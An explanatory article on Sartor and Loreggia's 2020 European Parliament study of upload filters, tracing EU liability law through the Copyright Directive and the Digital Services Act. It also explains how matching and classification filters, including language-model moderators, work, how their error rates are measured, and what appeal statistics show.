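# Sartor and Loreggia's 2020 study of upload filters for the European Parliament

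## The study and the EU law of 2020

An upload filter is software that checks what people post online and accepts or rejects it before anyone else can see it. Large platforms rely on these filters because their users post far more than any staff could read. Filtering is one tool of content moderation, the governance of what users post on a platform. Moderators also remove posts that are already public, lower them in search results or label them. A filter that stops unlawful posts will also stop some lawful ones, so a law that pushes platforms to filter also restricts speech that legislators did not intend to restrict.

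In September 2020 the European Parliament published a 70-page study of this problem, *The impact of algorithms for online content filtering or moderation*. In it, Sartor and Loreggia (2020) explain how filters work, why they err and how EU law should treat them. Giovanni Sartor is a legal scholar at the European University Institute in Florence and the University of Bologna who works on the law of computing and artificial intelligence. Andrea Loreggia is a computer scientist specialising in artificial intelligence, and wrote under Sartor's supervision. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) asked for the study, and one of the Parliament's policy departments commissioned it. The study's opinions are the authors' own and do not bind the Parliament.

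Sartor and Loreggia argue that platforms need automated filtering, and that the law should not discourage it, because nobody can prevent harm on large platforms by hand. But filters make mistakes even when a platform builds and runs them in good faith. If the law held platforms liable for every unlawful post that slipped through, they would block a great deal of lawful material to protect themselves. Sartor and Loreggia therefore think platforms should be free to filter, and even to remove lawful posts that do not suit their communities, without losing their legal protection. The law should require filtering only where software can reliably recognise the target, which in 2020 meant copies of precisely identified items and detectable variations on them. Users who lose a post should learn why and be able to get a human decision.

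Sartor and Loreggia returned to the subject with Federico Galli of the University of Bologna in *The Regulation of Content Moderation* (Galli, Loreggia and Sartor, 2023), a 25-page book chapter. It again covers filtering techniques, their failings and the steps that regulation would require. The main visible change is that the chapter ends with a review of existing legislation, whereas the 2020 study ended with options for a law that did not yet exist.

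### Why the Parliament asked in 2020

JURI had just been through a bitter dispute over filters. In 2016 the European Commission had proposed a new Copyright Directive, whose Article 13, later renumbered 17, dealt with platforms whose users upload copyrighted works. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* (2019), five parliamentary committees discussed the proposal, and JURI voted on a compromise on 20 June 2018. European Sources Online's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright and related rights* reports that the full Parliament approved a revised negotiating position only that September. Negotiators reached a deal in February 2019, and the Parliament endorsed it on 26 March. Poland soon challenged Article 17 before the EU Court of Justice. Member states had until 7 June 2021 to put the directive into national law, so the study appeared after the political decision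 but before the rules had taken effect in most of Europe.

Article 17 does not use the words "upload filter", as supporters of the directive emphasised. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, replied in March 2019 that the article would still lead to filters. Platforms would be liable for infringing uploads unless they had made "best efforts" to keep the works off their sites, and BEUC saw no realistic way to show such efforts without software. It added that filters often cannot tell an infringement from a lawful quotation or parody, and listed four mistaken removals, including Facebook's blocking of a home-made Bach performance. These cases show that filters make mistakes, but not how often. BEUC's argument about incentives is stronger, and Sartor and Loreggia accept its central point.

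BEUC also quoted David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who called pressure for filtering before publication neither necessary nor proportionate. He expected the harm from errors to fall on artists who could not afford to litigate. Ulrich Kelber, Germany's data protection commissioner, whom BEUC quoted as well, worried that a few suppliers of filtering technology might end up gathering data on the users of many separate services.

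The other reason for the timing was the planned reform of the eCommerce Directive, the EU's basic law for online services since 2000. Its drafters had small and experimental companies in mind. By 2020, according to Sartor and Loreggia, Google handled more than 90% of web searches in Europe and Facebook more than 80% of social network use, and together they took about half of all spending on online advertising. Critics asked why firms of that size should not pay for harm their services made possible.

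Legislators had meanwhile started to add duties for platforms piece by piece. A German law of 2017 gave social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously illegal posts and seven days for less obvious ones, with fines of up to 50 million euros for repeated failure. An EU directive of 2018 on audiovisual media required member states to ensure that video platforms protect minors from harmful videos and everyone from incitement to violence or hatred. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, a chapter in a 2025 Cambridge volume on disinformation, names the growing risk of regulatory fragmentation as one of the main reasons for the Commission's reform.

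That reform became the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation that the Commission proposed in December 2020, three months after the study appeared, and that has applied in full since 17 February 2024. The DSA keeps the conditional protection from liability in the eCommerce Directive of 2000 and adds duties of care and transparency, which are heaviest for the largest platforms. Sartor and Loreggia expected it to replace the directive entirely, but it took over only the liability rules and left the rest in force. Keller and Barata, in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, describe it as building on the older law.

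### The hosting exemption and the ban on general monitoring

The legal starting point in 2020 was a pair of articles in the eCommerce Directive, whose text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 14 concerns hosting providers, services that store content supplied by their users, such as social networks and video sites. A hosting provider is not liable for what a user stores there if it meets either of two conditions:

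- it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or information and, where someone claims damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent; or
- once it has such knowledge or awareness, it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it.

The protection covers liability only. Under Article 14(3) a court or authority can still order the provider to end or prevent an infringement. (Sartor and Loreggia attribute this power to Article 15, which is a slip.)

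Article 15 bars member states from giving providers a general duty to monitor what users send through their services or store on them, or to search for signs that users are breaking the law. States may, however, require providers to report alleged illegal activities to the authorities.

Sartor and Loreggia explain what the two articles together imply if read literally. Article 15 rules out any law that would make a platform filter everything its users upload, because such a law would impose a general obligation to monitor. A state that may not impose this duty also cannot hold a platform liable for failing to perform it. A platform would therefore never be liable for unlawful posts that it could have discovered only by automated analysis.

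Sartor and Loreggia give three reasons for this hands-off approach. Lawmakers wanted to spare a young industry the cost of preventive measures and lawsuits, they feared that nervous providers would censor lawful speech, and they assumed that nobody could effectively monitor so much material. The last reason is now the weakest, since software does such monitoring daily. The industry's largest companies are no longer young either. Only the concern for users' speech still fully applies, and most of the study's caution about compulsory filtering is based on it.

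Because the exemption depends on ignorance, a platform that looks for unlawful posts may acquire knowledge that makes it lose protection. A similar problem had already arisen in the United States in 1995, when a New York court treated an online service that moderated its users' posts as a publisher responsible for them. Congress responded with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which includes a "Good Samaritan" clause under which a provider does not become liable because it removes objectionable material in good faith. Sartor and Loreggia recommend the same principle for Europe. They misdate the American statutes, giving 1999 for the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, and 2000 for the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which it passed in 1998. Both were in place before the EU adopted its own directive.

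### The "best efforts" duty in copyright

Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, in the part headed *Measures to achieve a well-functioning marketplace for copyright*, departs from this scheme for platforms that give the public access to works uploaded by users. It treats the platform itself as communicating those works to the public, which means that the platform needs permission from the rightholders. Article 17(3) then withdraws the hosting exemption for these cases. Without permission the platform is liable, unless it can demonstrate under Article 17(4) that it has done all of the following:

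- made best efforts to obtain an authorisation;
- made best efforts, by "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep off its service the specific works for which rightholders have supplied the necessary information;
- acted expeditiously to remove or block works after a sufficiently substantiated notice, and made best efforts to prevent their future upload.

BEUC's prediction is persuasive because the platform bears the burden of proof. Sartor and Loreggia conclude that platforms may need automated detection to meet the second requirement, given the technology of 2020, and upload filters in the strict sense to meet the third. Article 17(5) eases the duty by taking into account the size and type of the service and the cost of suitable tools. Services less than three years old with a turnover below 10 million euros need only seek authorisation and act on notices. Once they pass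 5 million monthly visitors, they must also try to stop repeat uploads.

It is far from obvious how the duty to keep listed works off a platform fits with Article 17(8), which rules out any general monitoring obligation. Even to block a single listed song, software has to compare every upload with the list. Sartor and Loreggia identify whether the two are consistent as a key issue and leave it open at this point.

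Sartor and Loreggia also do not mention some of the safeguards in Article 17. Article 17(7) protects lawful uses such as quotation, criticism and parody, and Article 17(9) requires a complaint procedure with human review of decisions to block or remove content. When they later propose very similar remedies for all automated removals, they argue by analogy with data protection law. The copyright rules, which the Parliament had recently approved, would have been a closer precedent.

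### Regulating speakers, platforms and states

Sartor and Loreggia distinguish three layers of regulation, citing the American legal scholar Jack Balkin for the first two. Primary regulation restricts what users may post, through laws on defamation, hate speech or copyright. Such laws are hard to enforce online because communities are vast, posters are difficult to trace and lawsuits are expensive.

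Secondary regulation sets rules for platforms in order to influence the people who post on them. A legislator can require specific precautions such as spam filters, require providers to retain data for law enforcement, or make providers liable for what their users do, as Article 17(4) does. The typical danger of such regulation is "collateral censorship", in which a platform responds to the rules by suppressing useful and legitimate posts.

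Tertiary regulation governs how states regulate platforms. The study's main example is Article 15 of the eCommerce Directive, which bars governments from ordering a platform to scan every post but does not stop the platform from doing so on its own initiative. In much of the public argument over upload filters, people confused a ban on such orders with a ban on the scanning itself.

The layers separate the purposes of rules better than they separate the legal texts, because every EU directive, including the one that contains Article 17, is formally an instruction to member states. Article 15 names only member states, so its wording does not bind the EU legislature. This may be why the drafters of the Copyright Directive put another ban on general monitoring in Article 17 itself.

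### Kinds of filtering

Sartor and Loreggia use "filtering" broadly, to mean any classification of user content that determines who can see it. A filter may exclude content for everyone, exclude it only for some users, such as minors, or rank it higher or lower. They classify filters by six features. Most of the examples in the table are theirs, but they give none for transparent or secret filtering, so simple illustrations have been added for those two.

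| Feature | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Central | YouTube applies its policies across the whole platform |
| | Decentralised | Reddit communities set and enforce their own rules |
| When | Before publication | A blogger reads each comment before it appears |
| | After publication | YouTube takes down a video that people have already watched |
| Initiative | Reactive | A user flags a post and a moderator then decides |
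| | Proactive | A platform searches for known images of child abuse |
| Openness | Transparent | The uploader receives a notice with the reason for removal |
| | Secret | A post disappears from other users' view and its author hears nothing |
| Challenge | Contestable | Under US copyright law, blocked material returns if the uploader objects and the rightholder does not sue |
| | Not contestable | A search engine delists a page at the request of a person named on it, without hearing the publisher |
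| Who | Manual | A blogger decides which contributions to keep |
| | Automated | A large platform blocks copies of copyrighted works |
| | Hybrid | Software picks out possible hate speech and a person decides |

The features are related. Filtering before publication is always proactive, since nobody can complain about a post that nobody has seen. A right of challenge is of little use if the filtering is secret. An upload filter in the strict sense is automated, proactive and active before publication, but it can be open or secret, and a platform can allow or refuse appeals. Sartor and Loreggia's proposals for users' remedies concern these last two choices.

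The study's subtitle, "Upload filters", is narrower than its subject, which includes software that checks posts already online and systems that pass doubtful cases to people. Sartor and Loreggia point out that until recently large communities could only react to complaints, because people could not examine every post. Software has removed that limit much more fully for some kinds of content than for others, depending on what the filter has to recognise.

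## How filters recognise content

Sartor and Loreggia organise their account of filtering technology by medium, from text to images, video and speech, but the distinction between matching and classification matters more for the law. Matching is a largely mechanical comparison of a post with a list of already identified items, such as a particular song or photograph. Classification involves deciding whether a previously unseen post belongs to a forbidden category, such as hate speech, and often depends on what the post means. The study's later proposals on compulsory filtering are based on this distinction.

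### Matching known items

The crudest form of matching uses metadata, the information that accompanies a file, such as a song's title, performer and length. A platform can search it for the titles of protected works. Sartor and Loreggia consider the method inaccurate. Two songs can share a title, many files have missing or incorrect metadata, and users can change it to escape detection.

Hashing identifies a file by its contents. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, and always gives the same code for the same file. The platform keeps a database of the hashes of unwanted files, computes the hash of each new upload and looks for it in the database. It does not have to keep the files themselves, which is useful where possessing them is a crime. With an ordinary hash function, even the slightest change to a file produces a completely different hash. A match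 is therefore very strong evidence that two files are identical, but saving a picture in another format or cutting a second from a song prevents a match.

Fingerprinting gets round this by recording features that a person would see or hear, such as the frequencies in a song or the movement of objects in a video. A simple example for pictures comes from Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper by the British communications regulator:

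1. Convert the picture to greyscale and shrink it.
2. Divide it into a grid of five by five squares and average the brightness within each square.
3. Write 1 or 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average of all the squares.

The resulting 25 digits are the fingerprint, which Ofcom calls a perceptual hash. A copy saved at lower quality has almost the same pattern of light and dark, and so almost the same digits. The software measures how much two fingerprints differ and reports a match if the difference is below a threshold that the operator chooses. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

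The comparison is between whole pictures, not the objects in them. Ofcom explains that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

### PhotoDNA, the terrorist-content database and Content ID

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, finds known images of child sexual abuse. According to Microsoft, offenders had been evading exact matching by resizing photographs or putting small marks on them, and PhotoDNA recognises the altered versions. The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, in its description *PhotoDNA*, calls the method "robust hashing" to distinguish it from ordinary hashing. Sartor and Loreggia write that PhotoDNA uses "a hash mechanism", which wrongly implies that changing a single pixel defeats it, because they explain earlier that hashing finds only exact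 copies. PhotoDNA fits what their study calls fingerprinting.

Microsoft has not published the full PhotoDNA algorithm, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs it from what is known. PhotoDNA reduces a picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels and divides these into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it records four numbers, which measure how sharply the brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically, producing a list of 144 numbers.

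Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on images including 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. At a threshold Steinebach considers a reasonable compromise, about 99% of compressed or resized copies still matched the original. Copies that had lost a single row and column of pixels matched just as well, but the match rate fell sharply with larger crops. PhotoDNA tolerates most everyday edits, but it handles cropping less well than its reputation suggests. It can also give similar codes to different photographs taken moments apart. The method is not specific to child abuse material, and Steinebach warns that anyone who replaced the database could use the same infrastructure to search for other content.

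The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation of technology companies, runs a shared database of hashes of terrorist content. Sartor and Loreggia reported more than 200,000 hashes in 2020. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) gives about 2.4 million at the end of 2025, representing about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. According to GIFCT's website, the database holds both exact and perceptual hashes, which may partly explain why there are more hashes than items. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. X, which helped to found it as Twitter, left during that year.

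A member that finds a terrorist video on its platform computes its hash and adds it to the database if the video meets the shared criteria. When someone uploads the same video to another member's platform, that platform computes the hash, finds the match and flags the post for human review. Members don't have to remove content just because another member has listed it.

The matching is mechanical, but somebody first had to decide that the item belonged in the database. Most of the hashes are labelled by type of behaviour, and about three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. People can disagree about whether a video glorifies terrorism or reports on it, and the database passes one company's judgement to many others. By the end of 2025 members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes, though nearly all of it agreed with the listing. Outsiders can check even less,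 and Ofcom notes that it may be impossible to find out why a hash is in a database, particularly where the law forbids possessing the original.

YouTube's Content ID uses matching to find copyrighted material. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, rightholders supply reference recordings, and the system checks each video against them when a user uploads it. Ofcom says observers widely assume that this comparison relies on perceptual hashing. If a video matches, YouTube blocks it, runs advertisements on it or only tracks its audience, depending on the rightholder's settings. The result can differ between countries because rightholders tell YouTube in which territories they own the work.

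YouTube's *Best practices for references* also allows rightholders to set a minimum length or percentage for a match, to count only sound or only pictures, and to send claims to a person for review. It excludes karaoke recordings and overly generic material from matching. These settings can reduce unwanted claims, but they do not resolve BEUC's objection about lawful quotation, because ten seconds of a song produce the same match whether or not the use is lawful.

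### Classifying new content

The simplest filter for new posts is a blacklist of words, such as insults and racial slurs. Software compares the words of each post with the list and blocks the post, flags it or deletes only the offending expressions. Misspellings, slang and emojis easily defeat it. A more serious problem is that it also catches harmless posts that use the same words. Sartor and Loreggia point out that blocking every phrase that may refer to ethnicity would stop racist abuse, but also every post that condemns racism.

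Natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, tries to work out what a text means. In Sartor and Loreggia's description, the software splits a text into words, identifies each as a noun, verb and so on, and works out the structure of the sentences. It then picks out names, determines what individual words mean and what the text is about, and estimates whether the writer's attitude is positive or negative. In the sentence "They called my neighbours vermin and nobody in the shop objected", for example, a blacklist might catch "vermin". Analysing the grammar shows that the writer is reporting what other people said. Sentiment analysis alone would find the text negative, without showing that the writer disapproves of the insult rather than the neighbours.

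Even software that understood every sentence would need a definition of hate speech to detect it. Sartor and Loreggia quote two. The United Nations definition includes pejorative language about people because of their religion, nationality or other identity, while the one in EU criminal law covers only public incitement to violence or hatred. A contemptuous joke about a nationality could fall under the UN definition but be legal in Europe.

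By 2020 most of these filters learned from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Developers gave a program a large set of posts that people had labelled as hateful or not, and it learned to label new posts similarly. The most successful programs were neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by weighted connections. Words or pixels enter as numbers, each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on the result, and the last layer produces the classification. When this differs from the human label, the training procedure adjusts the weights. Training reduces errors gradually and does not guarantee the correct answer to any one example, although Sartor and Loreggia write that the network will give the correct answer next time. An engineer can trace every number through such a network without finding a reason that the person whose post it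 rejected would understand.

For podcasts and videos, filters first use speech recognition to turn the spoken words into text, then apply the methods for text. Mistakes in the transcript carry over into the classification. The transcript also leaves out tone of voice and whatever is on the screen.

Memes combine a picture with a short text and spread as people copy them. Software has to analyse the image and text together, because the combination can be hateful even when neither part is objectionable by itself. For example, the caption "Time to take out the rubbish" would be harmless above a picture of a full bin, but above a photograph of a family outside a mosque it would be an attack on Muslims. A text classifier and an image classifier working separately could both let the meme through. Other memes borrow hateful material to ridicule it, so recognising the material is not enough to identify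 a hateful meme. Facebook gave researchers a collection of 10,000 memes to help them develop better detection.

Facebook had also built a system called Whole Post Integrity Embeddings, which analysed a post's pictures, words and comments together and checked for several kinds of violation at once. The company removed about 4.4 million items of drug-sale content in the third quarter of 2019, and said it had detected 97.6% of them before users reported them. That percentage covers only the items Facebook removed, so it excludes offers of drugs that both the software and users missed.

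### One post in the hybrid pipeline

Sartor and Loreggia think a filter should be judged together with the people it works with on large platforms. Suppose a user posts the mosque meme. The meme is new, so the platform finds no match in its databases, and a classifier estimates how likely it is to be hateful. The software would remove the meme at once if the score were very high and publish it if the score were very low. The meme gets a middling score, so it goes to a moderator, who understands the insult and blocks it.

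The platform can then add the moderator's decision to the training data, so that the classifier learns to deal with similar memes. It can also store a fingerprint of the meme and find copies by matching alone. If the software had removed the post automatically, the user could have complained, which would have sent the case to a moderator.

Moderators see the posts the classifier is uncertain about, but they see its confident mistakes only if a user complains or flags something. The new training data will therefore contain few corrections of those mistakes. A platform can reduce this problem by having moderators also check a random sample of the confident decisions, though this takes additional staff time.

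### Language models that apply a written policy

The classifiers of 2020 learned a platform's rules from labelled examples. If the platform changed its definition of hate speech, people had to relabel examples and developers had to retrain the classifier. Large language models can follow instructions in ordinary language, so they can apply the written rule itself. *Case as Judge* (2026) observes that a platform can then revise its policy without building a new training set.

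*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a language model can assess whether a post violates a policy. The software combines an instruction, the policy and the post into a single prompt *q*. The model then estimates Pr(*y* = 1 | *q*), the probability that the post violates the policy given everything in the prompt. The paper's example prompt also includes the user's name, biography, country, number of followers and recent posts. This context may help the model tell a joke from a threat, but the platform has to analyse more personal data for each decision.

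Moderation models differ in what they return. Google's ShieldGemma, one of the moderation models audited in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), computes a score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, with 0.5 as the dividing line, and gives no reasons. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as returning a label with an explanation. Users can dispute an explanation more easily than a score, though the explanation may not show how the model reached its answer.

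The wording of the policy reintroduces some of the old difficulties. *Policy Over Purpose* is about slurs that members of the insulted group have reclaimed. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy expressly mentions racial slurs, so it is unclear how the model should treat a post in which someone uses one about themselves. If the model applies the policy literally, it will make much the same mistake as a blacklist.

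*Case as Judge* reports that language models' results also depend on the format and length of the prompt and on where the relevant information appears in it, none of which should matter. A moderator who rewrites one sentence of a policy for clarity may change decisions on posts that the revision did not concern. The paper proposes keeping the model fixed and storing past cases as precedents, whose labels moderators can update when the policy changes. Neumann and Turk also point to high costs, bias and weaker performance outside English. They expect these problems to become negligible as models improve, but they doubt that written instructions alone can ever fully control what a model does.

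Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, says that it already uses language models for moderation. In a quarterly report quoted by WYSU (2025), the company said that the models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". It also used them to take posts out of human review when it was "highly confident" that they were acceptable, so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest. In March 2026 Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta was testing more advanced tools and would rely less on outside moderators. According to a statement quoted by RTÉ, the work that Meta wanted to hand over included repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders constantly change their tactics.

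heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta wants them to handle nine out of ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. This changes the middle of the pipeline that Sartor and Loreggia described, where people review the posts that the classifier cannot settle. If a language model takes over that work, fewer human decisions will be available as training data, and some users will reach a person only on appeal, if at all. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research into how platforms can use these models without violating freedom of expression.

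Employees told the Guardian that the new systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made fewer mistakes than people on average. Both accounts may be right, since average accuracy across all posts can improve while decisions in smaller languages, or on posts like the mosque meme, get worse.

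## How often filters err and how errors are corrected

Average accuracy, the measure Meta quotes for its language models, hides a good deal because a filter can go wrong in two ways. Sartor and Loreggia treat filtering as a choice between two classes, harmful ("positive") and harmless ("negative"), so each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | The post is harmful | The post is harmless |
|---|---|---|
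| The filter treats it as harmful | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| The filter treats it as harmless | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Sartor and Loreggia define four measures from these counts but give no worked example. Suppose users post 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the filter has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. It catches 950 harmful items and misses 50. It also removes 1% of the 999,000 harmless items, or 9,990.

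| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful posts that the filter catches | 95% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of harmless posts that it lets through | 99% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of removed posts that are harmful | 8.7% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all posts | Share of decisions that are correct | 99.0% |

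More than nine in ten of the removed posts are harmless. The filter's accuracy is still high because it correctly leaves 989,010 harmless posts up. A filter that removed nothing would be even more accurate, at 99.9%.

Precision is so low because harmful posts are rare. If *p* is the share of posts that are harmful,

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

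In the example, *p* is 0.1%. If it were 10%, the same filter would remove 95,000 harmful posts and 9,000 harmless ones, and its precision would be 91%. With *p* at 0.1%, specificity would have to rise to about 99.9% for half of the removals to be correct.

### The trade-off between the two errors

Sartor and Loreggia write that, at a given level of technology, a platform can usually reduce false negatives only by accepting more false positives. If the platform lowers the threshold above which its classifier removes posts, it removes more harmful posts but also more harmless ones. In their extreme example, a platform could get rid of all child abuse images by deleting every picture that shows uncovered parts of the body, but it would also delete many artistic and scientific images. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error.

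Sartor and Loreggia swap the terms "false positive" and "false negative" when they first describe the trade-off between the two errors, in section 2.4.6 of the study. They call lawful material that a filter wrongly classifies as unlawful a "false negative", although they have just defined unlawful material as positive. Section 3.5.1 gives the standard definitions.

Section 3.5.1 itself contains a less obvious mistake. Sartor and Loreggia write that a platform can improve sensitivity only by worsening specificity, "or equivalently" improve recall only by reducing precision. Sensitivity and recall are the same measure, but specificity and precision are different. Lowering the threshold for removal can never raise specificity, because the filter still removes every harmless post it removed before, but it can raise or lower precision. Suppose a filter removes 100 posts, of which 50 are harmful,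 and a lower threshold makes it remove another 100, of which 80 are harmful. Precision rises from 50% to 65%, while specificity falls slightly. Precision also changes when harmful posts become more or less common, even if the filter stays the same.

The difference matters to anyone writing a quality standard into law. The filter in the example would meet a required specificity of 99%, even though that requirement sounds strict.

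### YouTube's removals in early 2020

The study's most detailed error figures come from YouTube. In the first quarter of 2020, YouTube removed 6,111,008 videos for breaking its rules. Software had flagged 5,711,586 of them, or 93%, and people had flagged the other 399,422. Sartor and Loreggia illustrate the speed of automation by noting that YouTube removed 53% of the videos before anyone had watched them and another 28% after no more than ten views.

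Uploaders appealed against 165,941 removals (2.7% of the total), and YouTube reinstated 41,059 videos, which is 24.7% of those appealed and 0.67% of those removed. Neither percentage is the error rate, although an opponent of filters might quote the first and a defender the second.

If uncontested removals had been wrong as often as contested ones, YouTube would have taken down about 1.5 million acceptable videos in three months. That estimate is probably too high, because people tend to appeal when they think they have a good case. The 0.67% figure is too low, because it treats every uncontested removal as correct. Some uploaders will not have known how to appeal or thought it worth the trouble. The true share of wrongful removals probably lies between the two estimates, assuming that YouTube's senior moderators judged the appeals correctly.

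Even the true share would give only the precision of YouTube's removals. The figures leave out the videos that stayed up, both harmful and acceptable, so nobody can calculate sensitivity or specificity from them. They also combine removals initiated by software with those initiated by people.

A platform can estimate its filter's errors better by having people check random samples. In the invented example, 1,000 randomly chosen removals would include about 87 harmful posts, which is enough for a fair estimate of precision. But a random sample of 10,000 posts that the filter left up would probably contain one harmful post or none. At least where harm is rare, platforms therefore need to check far fewer posts to measure wrongful removals than to measure missed harm.

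### Who decides what the right answer is

Someone must also judge which decisions in a sample were right. Engineers call the answers they treat as correct the "ground truth", a term that apparently comes from mapmaking, where a surveyor can compare the map with the land. Sartor and Loreggia stress that the ground truth in filtering consists of human judgements about how a law, guideline or social norm applies to a post.

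Developers use people's judgements of posts both to train a classifier and to test it, so a test may not reveal a bias in those judgements. If the people who label posts tend to mistake a minority dialect for aggression, the classifier learns to remove harmless posts in that dialect. The test counts those removals as true positives, so measured accuracy can be excellent despite the errors.

Sartor and Loreggia mention that people disagree about whether a community should accept pictures of breastfeeding, LGBTQ+ books and the pages of sex workers. They think the correct label is usually clear for child abuse images and for copyright. This seems too optimistic for copyright, because quotation and parody can be lawful.

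Sartor and Loreggia's examples of failure have different causes. On 15 March 2019 a terrorist attacked worshippers at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live from a helmet camera. Neither software nor moderators stopped the video before people could find it on Facebook, YouTube and elsewhere. The correct label was not in doubt, but a live broadcast has no earlier copy for a filter to match.

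YouTube made the opposite error when it removed thousands of videos of atrocities in Syria, which prosecutors might have needed as evidence of crimes against humanity. Sartor and Loreggia observe that this footage looked very similar to the Christchurch video, although its publishers wanted to convey a very different message. A labeller who sees only the violence could reasonably disagree with one who knows where the footage came from.

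In the third case, in 2018, a musician who had posted ten hours of white noise received five copyright claims through Content ID, based on other white-noise videos intended for sleep therapy. The error had nothing to do with meaning. White-noise recordings sound much alike, so there were few distinctive features to compare. YouTube's current rule against overly generic reference material is a more suitable remedy than better human labels, which would not have helped.

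### From the study's remedies to the DSA

Since filters will always make some mistakes, Sartor and Loreggia want the law to give users a way to correct them. Platforms should tell users when software has blocked, removed or demoted their posts, and why. Users should be able to object, give their reasons and have a person decide. People harmed by a post should have a similar right to challenge a decision to leave it up. Platforms could use software to separate genuine complaints from spam.

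Sartor and Loreggia think the explanation given to the uploader could simply name the type of violation, such as nudity, hate or the infringement of a particular work. This is feasible, but it gives the uploader little help in contesting the decision. Someone whose footage of a war crime is removed as "violent content" can't tell whether the platform overlooked the video's purpose or considered it irrelevant.

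Sartor and Loreggia argue by analogy with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. When software makes important decisions about people using their personal data, Article 22 lets them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article may also apply directly to some platform decisions. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities accept that showing a user particular content through a recommender system may count as such a decision, notably where the consequences are serious. However, that applies to the person who sees the content, while the study is mainly about the person who posted it.

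The DSA turned most of these proposals into law in four articles:

- Article 15 requires providers to report publicly on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of automated systems.
- Article 17 requires hosting providers to give users reasons for restricting their content, and to disclose whether they used automated means.
- Article 20 requires online platforms to offer a free complaint procedure for six months after a decision. Suitably qualified staff must supervise it, and platforms may not decide complaints solely by automated means.
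- Article 21 allows users to take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

Users can invoke these rights when a platform enforces its own rules as well as when it enforces the law. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People can also contest a platform's refusal to act on their report of illegal content, according to the Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

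The DSA requires less human review than Sartor and Loreggia wanted. They wanted a person to reassess any automated decision that a user challenges. Article 20 requires only that staff supervise the review, so software may still do much of it. The DSA also does not require a person to look at a post before it is removed. Staff who speak smaller languages may also be hard to find. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish comparison of eight platforms' transparency reports, found that LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators. YouTube had three for every million Danish users, and Snapchat had 21.

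### What the newer figures measure

Since the DSA began to apply, users have appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal procedures. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of these, or almost 50 million. The rate is not far from YouTube's 24.7% in 2020, and both rates cover only contested decisions.

Out-of-court bodies disagree with platforms more often. They reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of these bodies, which covers six social media services, gives a breakdown in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). It runs from April 2025 to March 2026 and covers these decisions in which staff saw the content:

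| Dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up a post | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |

Overall, the Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it reviewed. In another 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the Centre found for the user by default, without reviewing the content, because the platform did not supply it. Including these cases would raise the rate to 88%.

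The results on hate speech count against the view that platforms mainly remove too much. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed only 77 removals for hate speech and overturned 45% of them. It also reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported for hate speech, and overturned 70%. Organisations as well as individuals bring these complaints, and they may choose the clearest cases. The Centre also judges posts by the platform's own policies, so its decisions do not show how much of this material was illegal.

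Decisions took 65 days on average, by which time most posts will have lost their audience. The Centre still doesn't receive consistent information on whether platforms follow its decisions. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists this as one of five problem areas, along with disagreement over which decisions users can contest, the exchange of case information, fees, and how platforms tell users about the procedure.

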